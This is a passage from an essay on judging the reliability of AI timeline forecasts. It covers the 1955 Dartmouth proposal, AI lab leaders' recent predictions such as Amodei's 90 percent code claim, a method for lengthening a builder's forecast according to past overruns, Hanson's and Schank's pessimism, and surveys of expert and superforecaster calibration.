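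In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but computers took about 40 to beat the champion. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser concluded that early researchers had been too optimistic, though less so than people now say, and that most of them had become more cautious by the mid-1970s.

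### The Dartmouth proposal and its critic

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a case in which people with good records made a poor AI forecast. In 1955, four scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and the organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of them.

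The four could hardly have been better qualified. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and John McCarthy and Minsky were talented mathematicians. Their proposal divided the problem sensibly and anticipated several of the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues think that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, and that it was wildly wrong. (This is a little harsh, because a significant advance on one problem is a much smaller promise than solving them all.)

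Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He saw a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He also explained why ambiguous language would be so hard for computers. He was right about all this, but he also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, which was badly wrong.

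Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a sensible reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to trust the wrong side. They suggest that the Dartmouth group was confident because its members had repeatedly solved complicated problems with simple models, and AI looked like another such problem. The group was in effect taking an outside view, but it used the wrong reference class, its members' own earlier successes. A builder who has made several excellent products could easily make the same mistake about AGI. Dreyfus correctly saw that progress would be slow, but he wrongly assumed that it would stop.

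### Forecasts from today's laboratories

Leaders of AI laboratories now make forecasts with much nearer dates, so we can already check some of them.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed |
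| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not met at Anthropic by June 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg: AI does "maybe half" the development on one project | April 2025 | April 2026 | Due, but only Meta's own figures could settle it |
| Sam Altman: AI systems that can find new insights, "likely" | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Came true |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | By October 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
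| Musk: AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | August 2026 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Musk: Grok 5 will be AGI | September 2026 | None | No outcome yet |

Altman's forecast came true when an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But Altman gave no number and didn't say how impressive the insights would be, so a much smaller discovery might also have counted. Amodei gave a number and a date, which made it far easier for him to be wrong. WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's forecast, which also has a number, but outsiders can't see the project. The table also contains only a selection of forecasts that made the news.

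### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where it wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

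People began repeating the forecast in stronger terms almost immediately. A photo caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, left out the "may" and reported Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

He also didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was clearly wrong, since ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported after the six months were up that the industry was nowhere near 90 percent. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the most careful assessment in October 2025, seven months after the forecast. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own code, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff added to their shared code, although a few teams had reached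 90 percent.

Amodei disagreed, saying in an interview that autumn that it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90 percent of the code within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". He had also complained that people judged the forecast a failure only because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Redwood Research was glad he had made the forecast and objected mainly to his reluctance to say it had been wrong.

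Redwood guessed that the true figure would reach 90 percent between nine and 15 months after the forecast. In June 2026, 15 months after the forecast, Anthropic announced that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its new production code (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude*). Anthropic would probably have said so if the figure had reached 90 percent. If it had not, the forecast needed more than two and a half times the six months Amodei had allowed, and even the sceptics at Redwood were slightly too optimistic.

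Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was kinder to Amodei. The writer had saved his forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that although it wasn't exactly right, AI might well be producing 90 percent of all new lines of code. That was an impression rather than a count. A month earlier, METR had mentioned that Anthropic's coding tool wrote about 4 percent of the changes programmers recorded on GitHub. That figure covers only one tool, so it doesn't refute the higher one, but it shows how far apart two apparently similar measures can be.

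The bigger problem for judging an AGI project is that the share of code written by AI is weak evidence of progress towards AGI. Redwood Research guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive even if it wrote 90 percent of their code, partly because it lets people produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. The same doubts apply to a newer figure in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, until it is clear what "leads" means.

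### Who marks the forecasts

Builders may misjudge their old forecasts as well as their new ones. In 1999 Kurzweil published a list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark them in random order. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They marked 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest.

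The researchers thought 42 percent was impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But investigations that Kurzweil had commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94 percent) in one case and 127 of 147 (86 percent) in another. He added that even the predictions marked wrong "were not all wrong". The lists divided the predictions differently, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but that can't explain such a large gap.

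A builder who thinks 94 percent of their forecasts came true has no reason to change how they forecast. A funder should therefore have someone else score the old forecasts, preferably someone who doesn't know the builder's own assessment, and show the builder the result.

### Money, staff and early dates

Builders also have reasons to give early dates whether or not they believe them. Buehler and colleagues noted that people who propose big public works may deliberately understate the time and cost to win approval. An early date can help an AGI builder attract investors, who would like their money back within a few years, and engineers, who would rather join the project that reaches AGI first. Redwood Research thought that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress sound fast, but also noted that Anthropic needs people to trust its warnings about the dangers of AI, which gives it a reason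 to be accurate.

Competition for money can produce optimistic forecasts even if every builder is honest. If five equally good teams have designs that would each take eight years, they might estimate 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The estimates are right on average, but investors and recruits who choose the team with the earliest date will pick the one that said four, and will wait twice as long as they expected. Someone who later studies only funded projects will conclude that builders are too optimistic, because the teams that said 10 and 12 years never got the money to start.

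Builders' actions can help in checking their forecasts. If a builder promises AGI in two years but asks for enough money to last six, the budget may be closer to what they really expect, though it could also be sensible caution. Having builders bet on their forecasts makes exaggeration expensive, but it probably won't correct sincere optimism, since the students in the second study were just as optimistic when they knew that somebody would check.

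Redwood Research worried that criticising missed forecasts, as its own article did, might discourage laboratory leaders from saying anything specific, and it asked for more forecasts with clear tests covering the next three to twelve months. These are also the most useful forecasts for measuring a builder's optimism, because we can check them soon.

### Correcting the date

The thesis students were too optimistic, but those who predicted longer times usually did take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). It is therefore better to adjust a builder's forecast than to ignore it. This can be done by finding out how much longer than predicted the builder's earlier projects took and lengthening the new forecast by the same proportion.

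In an invented example, a builder says at the end of 2026 that a new design will reach AGI in three years. An independent assessor has checked four of the builder's earlier goals.

| Earlier goal | Predicted time | Actual time | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech program | 2 years | 3 years | 1.5 |
| Planning program | 1 year | 2 years | 2.0 |
| Robot controller | 2 years | 5 years | 2.5 |
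| General reasoning system | 3 years | Unfinished after 6 years | At least 2.0 |

On average, the three finished projects took twice as long as predicted. Doubling the new project's three-year forecast to six years moves its expected finish to the end of 2032. It would finish in the middle of 2031 if it overran by as little as the speech program did, and in the middle of 2034 if it overran by as much as the robot controller did.

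The unfinished project is censored, meaning its final duration is still unknown, and leaving it out makes the builder's record look better than it is. If the project eventually takes nine years, its ratio will be 3, the average ratio will rise to 2.25, and the corrected forecast will be six years and nine months. If the builder never finishes it, it has no ratio, and it should lower the estimated chance of success rather than change the forecast date.

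Three or four projects are also too few to rely on alone. If comparable teams typically take 1.6 times as long as they predict, and we weight their record and the builder's equally, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.8. The forecast is then about five years and five months, or the spring of 2032.

This corrects only the date. If the design has a 5 percent chance of ever reaching AGI, it still has a 5 percent chance after the correction. The corrected date is the spring of 2032, about twice as far away as the three years the builder forecast. If we also assume that success, should it come, is equally likely before and after that date, the project has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching AGI by then.

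The multiplier can be wrong for several reasons. The builder may already have allowed for past delays, and the correction would then count them twice, so it helps to ask how they arrived at the date. The old projects may have been much easier than AGI, as they are in this example, and harder projects could overrun by more. One miss is also a poor basis for a multiplier, so we can't estimate from Amodei's forecast about code how late Anthropic's "powerful AI" will be.

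The method also fails if the builder's date keeps moving. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. When the wait grows like this, stretching the latest wait by a fixed proportion only produces another date that will probably move, so it is safer to treat the forecast as having no date.

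## Checking for excessive pessimism

A forecaster can overcorrect for a builder's optimism. Someone who starts from a low base rate, lowers it for past failures and then doubles the time to completion has pushed the estimate toward pessimism at every step. The result may be as poorly justified as the builder's own forecast. People whose own hopes for AI were disappointed are especially likely to overcorrect.

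### A veteran changes his mind

When reporters in the 1970s and 1980s asked the AI researcher Roger Schank about the prospects for intelligent machines, he always told them that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. In *AI?*, a short essay for the website Edge, Schank (2008) admitted that this had seemed a safe answer because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. He no longer believed it, partly because he was much older and "we are barely closer to creating smart machines".

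Schank's other reason came from the failure of expert systems, programs that followed rules based on what human experts know. These programs got slower as programmers added rules, whereas human experts get faster as they learn more. He concluded that people don't know how they do most of what they do, so they can't write it down for a machine. He now expected smart computers to be separate specialists, such as one covering every shipping accident in history and another covering every interesting sales story. He predicted that AI in the traditional sense would not come in his lifetime or his grandson's.

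Hanson quoted the essay approvingly and said he had reached much the same view after nine years in AI research. He described it as the standard opinion of the field's "old-timers". They thought AI needed many small innovations, and they had a rough sense of how many were missing and how fast new ones came.

Yudkowsky replied on 31 May 2008 in *A Premature Word on AI*. He distinguished what Schank might have learned about the human mind from what Schank could know about research nobody had done yet. To know the shortest time the best solution would take, Schank would have to know the solution. Yudkowsky thought Schank had made one forecast when he was hopeful and another when he was disappointed, with no better grounds for the second. He argued that someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem should allow for a much longer wait and a much shorter one.

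Hanson answered that Schank and the others had far more experience of trying to build intelligent machines than Yudkowsky, who had simply assumed that they were careless about the future. Yudkowsky had called most of the field's elders "formidable old warriors with hopelessly obsolete arms and armor". Hanson bet that in twenty years Yudkowsky's idea of the best age for a researcher would be twenty years higher. (Yudkowsky, who was 28, said he expected to be past his own best at 40.)

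A veteran's report that decades of work on an approach have achieved little is good evidence against another decade of the same approach. But Schank's evidence came mostly from programs that relied on hand-written rules, and he used it to predict how every other method would perform for two generations.

Neither side expected computing power to matter as much as it did. Hanson said the old-timers gave it only moderate weight, and Yudkowsky dismissed it as "a mysterious answer to a mysterious question". He hoped for theoretical insights on the level of Pearl's work on causality. Today's systems depend heavily on enormous amounts of computing power, so Yudkowsky was right to allow for a surprise but wrong about its source.

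### Measuring the distance covered

Hanson writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that, at a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked a few people who had worked in the field for 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10 percent and hadn't noticed progress speeding up.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, then

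years remaining = 20 × (1 − f) / f

That gives 180 years for 10 percent and 380 years for 5 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

The method is attractive because it asks people what they have seen instead of what they expect. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers who were asked directly for a date tended to give one 30 or 40 years away. She suggested that a direct question might prompt people to take the inside view, which is usually optimistic, while a question about past progress prompts them to take the outside view. But she also listed explanations less favorable to the method. Hanson had questioned only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own. Or perhaps nobody can estimate either quantity well enough for the answers to be meaningful.

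Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017. The table gives some of them, with the years remaining according to the formula.

| Subfield | Asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | Steady | 380 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Speeding up | Over 1,980 |
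| Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slowing down | 180 |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | Speeding up | 180 |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Speeding up | 380 |
| Explanations that humans can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Two researchers also said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules) had passed human level 20 years earlier. A third put progress in the closely related field of constraint reasoning at only 10 percent of the distance to human level, so estimates differed widely even among specialists in neighbouring subjects.

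*Hanson AI Expert Survey*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists the answers in a table. According to the summary at the top, only one person had noticed acceleration, but the table lists four. The last three people to comment on the pace, in 2015 and 2016, all told Hanson that progress had sped up within the previous five years. His own data had therefore begun to contradict the assumption of a steady pace.

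### Where the extrapolation breaks

A steady pace is a poor assumption when the resources going into a field are growing exponentially. One dollar that earns 10 percent a year takes about 217 years to become $1 billion, but only about 24 more to become $10 billion. An investor who assumed a steady pace after reaching the first $1 billion would expect the full $10 billion to take over 2,000 years in total. A subfield that has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years would need 380 more at the same average pace, but only about 26 if its pace doubled immediately and then every five years.

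Critics of Hanson's method pointed out how much growth in computing power it assumes. The computing power available for AI had grown roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before he asked his question. The answers he got implied an average wait of about 372 years at the same rate of progress, which would mean similar growth in computing power throughout. If computing prices and the world economy followed their past trends for that long, the largest training run would use about 10^53 times as much computing power as in 2020, vastly more than the critics thought evolution had needed to produce human brains.

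Hanson could reply that computing power wasn't what held the field back, as the old-timers believed. But he has also suggested that better hardware is what lets researchers find better algorithms. If he is right, his extrapolation does imply an absurd amount of hardware.

The method's reliance on subfields is another weakness. AI Impacts noted that a system might count as AGI after reaching human level in only a few subfields, which would make the method too pessimistic. But some necessary subfields might not exist yet, which would make it too optimistic. Hanson also treated progress in each subfield as separate, whereas large language models improved translation, question answering and programming together. The people he asked in 2012 had spent 20 years watching mostly other techniques.

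The answer also depends heavily on who gives it. A larger survey in 2016 asked researchers the same question, and 67 percent reported acceleration. A simple extrapolation gave 36 years using all the answers, but 142 years using only answers from researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield. These veterans had seen more of the field's history, but much of it came before the methods changed.

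In September 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). He argued that most innovation comes in many small steps, so progress is unlikely to arrive in one enormous jump. If the average wait is 200 years and success is equally likely every year, the chance of it next year is half a percent. Hanson thought even that was too high, because someone with many steps left can usually tell they aren't close. He saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an impressive advance but no more unusual than earlier ones, and the boom around it as similar to earlier booms.

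This argument is reasonable if veterans can tell how many steps are left. If they can't, steady past progress doesn't help much, because a field can advance steadily and still be much closer to its goal than anybody thinks.

### How the pessimists have fared

Hanson's extrapolations for language and reasoning have done very badly. At the rate he was given in 2013, natural language processing would have reached human level in 2093. As of December 2026, AI systems write essays and programs, translate, explain their answers, answer specialist questions and prove new theorems. Melanie Mitchell, who gave the estimate for analogical reasoning, is known for puzzles that show how one string of letters changes and ask a person to change another in the same way. About a decade after her estimate, someone gave ten such puzzles to one of OpenAI's models, and it solved nine.

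The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalled that around 2008 he had agreed with most of his colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature", but that less than two decades later AI was transforming the world. Scepticism like Schank's was therefore not unusual at the time.

We still can't score Schank's main forecast, because "as smart as we are" has no agreed test. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI has arrived, he was wrong by at least a generation. But someone who agrees with Schank that an intelligent machine would need dreams, intuitions and a personality could say that nobody has built one. His prediction about specialists is easier to judge. A single general model can now discuss shipping accidents, sales and foreign policy, so smart computers didn't take the form he expected, though they do some of the jobs he had in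 mind.

Slow progress, like a builder's old failures, therefore counts for less against a new design if the methods and resources have changed since.

### One in a billion

A pessimist can also assign a probability that is far too small. In 2010, a LessWrong member who thought Yudkowsky had an inflated idea of his own importance gave him less than a one in a billion chance of playing a critical role in building a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky asked what the critic thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't. He also objected to ruling out a belief because only a deluded person would hold it, instead of examining the relevant facts.

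Another reader thought that even a conservative calculation gave him at least a one in 10,000 chance. Such a figure is easy to reach. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anybody builds a Friendly AI, and that ten of the 10,000 people working on the problem would be critical to its success. Each of the 10,000 then has, on average, a one in 10,000 chance of playing a critical part in building one.

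The reader's main argument works even if that calculation is probably wrong. Suppose the critic is 90 percent confident in the reasoning behind one in a billion and gives the other calculation a weight of 10 percent. The overall chance is

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

This is 10,000 times the critic's figure, and almost all of it comes from the calculation that the critic thinks is probably wrong. To keep the estimate near one in a billion, the critic would have to give that calculation a weight of about one in 100,000 or less, and very few people have earned that much confidence in their own reasoning about the future of AI.

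A reader in the same discussion showed how extreme such a number is with a thought experiment about a machine that always prints 1 if some claim is true, and prints 0 or 1 at random if it is false. Someone who starts out giving the claim a one in a billion chance should need to see about thirty 1s in a row before thinking it as likely to be true as false. Anyone who would be convinced after fifteen didn't really believe the chance was one in a billion.

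One in a billion seems too low for Yudkowsky's chance of success, because he was already working full time on the problem and few other people were. It might be a fair guess for somebody picked at random from the world's population. Probabilities that small are sometimes right, as they can be for a lottery ticket, or for each of a billion rival theories when only one can be true.

A builder could abuse averaging over models by inventing one that gives the project a 50 percent chance and demanding that everybody give it some weight. Even a weight of 1 percent would guarantee the project a chance of at least 0.5 percent. If all 72 projects in the 2020 survey did this for their chance of being first, their chances would add up to at least 36 percent before anybody had looked at a design. A model should therefore get weight only if there is evidence for it, such as a correct prediction.

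The method makes little difference to moderate estimates but much more to claims of near-certainty. The small team with three missed goals had about a 0.15 percent chance of being first to AGI. Giving 10 percent of the weight to a model in which the chance is 2 percent raises this to about 0.34 percent, which is still small. But if a builder is 99.9 percent sure of success and gives 10 percent of the weight to a model in which the chance of success is 50 percent, the estimated chance of failure rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

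So the critic was overconfident, as he had accused Yudkowsky of being. But one in 100,000 would still be a very poor chance, and showing that a critic's estimate is too low doesn't show that the builder's is right.

### Famous mistakes

Supporters of unlikely projects often quote eminent scientists who were too pessimistic. Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* collects several examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". A reactor was running within nine years, and one was generating electricity within 18. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said in a 1908 speech that he had distrusted himself ever since his prediction.

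Wright's case matters most here because he was the builder. He knew more about the obstacles than almost anybody, and Muehlhauser suspects this misled him. Because Wright couldn't see a way round the obstacles, he may have taken his own ignorance as evidence that the solution was far away. He kept working on the problem despite his pessimism, so a builder's low forecast doesn't prove that the design is bad.

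Muehlhauser also noticed a double standard among scientists he talked to. They agreed that the future was very hard to predict, and then confidently said that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. Predicting that AI won't arrive soon can be as bold as predicting that it will, even though it feels like proper scientific doubt.

A reader objected that Muehlhauser couldn't call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. Muehlhauser accepted this and corrected the article. He still thought that people contradict themselves if they claim to know little about the future but rule out a technology for 50 years. Another reader mentioned that we still don't have economical flying cars. Nobody becomes famous for correctly saying that something won't work, so a list of quotations like Rutherford's can't show how often such people are wrong.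 It has the same flaw as a list of a builder's failures that leaves out the successes.

Some of the famous pessimists may also have been reasonable. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10 percent, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky had used this as an example of bad judgement, but he reconsidered in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Readers had persuaded him that every route to a nuclear weapon may have depended on the Earth having a significant amount of one rare form of uranium. If so, nuclear weapons were very nearly impossible, and Fermi's estimate may have been justified, as a single success can't show that 10 percent was unreasonable.

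Yudkowsky asked for other cases in which the pessimists had been wrong but had the better argument at the time. One reader suggested the astronomers who rejected the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun. They reasoned that if it did, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see such a shift. The reasoning was sound, but the stars were much further away than they assumed.

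Another suggestion was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it would be unstable, but in 2004 two researchers isolated it. According to one reader, the theory was correct about a free-floating sheet, but people had forgotten that they could put the sheet on a backing. A proof that one method can't produce AGI could likewise be right about that method but not about a modified version of it.

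Pessimists get misquoted too, as Minsky and Simon were. Muehlhauser had listed Mortimer Taube, an information scientist, as saying in 1960 that machines couldn't play chess. A reader checked the source and found that Taube was making a philosophical point, that playing chess involves having experiences like a human player's, such as seeing how the pieces stand in relation to one another. A winning chess program doesn't refute that argument, though it may be a bad one.

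We can be very confident that some things won't happen. Nobody will square the circle, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Nobody will soon travel at close to the speed of light, because we know roughly how much energy that takes, and every practical engine falls far short. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI in general, because we don't know how much of any resource it requires. But a critic may be able to do one for a particular design if the builder's own test results show that it would need thousands of times more computing power than the builder can afford.

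One reader of Muehlhauser's article suggested that sceptics imagine it is 20 years from now and the technology exists, then explain how it happened. Another reader said that this sort of exercise never led to any new ideas. Muehlhauser himself recommended a better-tested method, estimating the low and high ends of a range separately. Ranges that people are 80 percent sure of usually contain the true figure only 30 to 40 percent of the time, but estimating each end separately raised this to nearly 60 percent in one experiment. He also advised people to write down what they expect *not* to happen. If they add a date, others can check their record as they would a builder's.

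### Have forecasters been too cautious about AI?

To find out whether people underestimate AI, we need questions that somebody chose before knowing the answers. Grace's surveys provide them. In 2016 she asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay, and in 2022 she asked a mostly new group the same questions.

The blogger Scott Alexander scored both surveys in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Among the milestones he could score in the first, the researchers had expected six too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the range they had been 90 percent sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

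The second survey looked much worse. Nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers predicted and none had come later. Three of the nine had happened before the survey. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, reached five more that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Nine milestones came early and none came late, but this exaggerates the researchers' bias. The earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late when Alexander scored the survey in 2023. The result still counts against them, because they had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. If their forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. However, the eight weren't independent, as one system accounted for five of them.

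Alexander suspected that many researchers weren't really forecasting. Someone who wants to sound hopeful but sensible might say "about six years" whenever they are asked. That answer would have looked brilliant in 2016, when it meant 2022, but foolish in 2022, when it meant 2028. In fact, the typical predicted date moved back by three years over those six. The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2016, the median date was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2138 for machines being able to do every occupation.

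Forecasts for mathematics have since proved even further off. In 2016 the researchers' median forecast was that AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. In 2022 they brought it forward to 2037. AI reached that level by 2026, 40 years ahead of the first forecast and 11 ahead of the second.

Even skilled forecasters seem to have made this mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the first results of a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The table shows how likely each group thought AI was to achieve what it later did.

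| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four happening would have been as high as 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6 percent by the experts'. If they had been independent, it would have been about one in 32,000 and one in 500. Both groups were therefore too cautious about AI, but the four outcomes together are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

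The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. So there is no good reason to apply the same correction for pessimism to forecasts about every ambitious technology.

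Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both rules had an advantage on questions about slow-moving quantities and dramatic events that didn't happen. But the rule that nothing changes fails on AI benchmarks. Expecting little to happen may help superforecasters in politics but make them less accurate in a fast-moving field.

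The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions with known answers and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore limited evidence that somebody can predict a singularity-level outcome.

Forecasters have begun to expect human-level AI sooner. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as in 2016. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported the survey's headline date, which is 14 years earlier than the 2061 of the 2016 survey. I. J. Good, by contrast, moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine later as he got older.

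In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The strict definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much.

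The panel may still have been too cautious about the near future. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI system on METR's benchmark could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. It reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

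All of this evidence is about AI as a whole, so it can easily mislead somebody judging one builder. Suppose it persuades a funder to raise their estimate of the chance that anybody will build AGI by 2036 from 50 to 70 percent. If a small team's share of that chance stayed the same, its probability of being first would rise from 0.34 to 0.48 percent. But the surprises came mainly from large neural networks, so a team working on something else should get a smaller share. If its share fell by just under 30 percent, that would cancel the gain.
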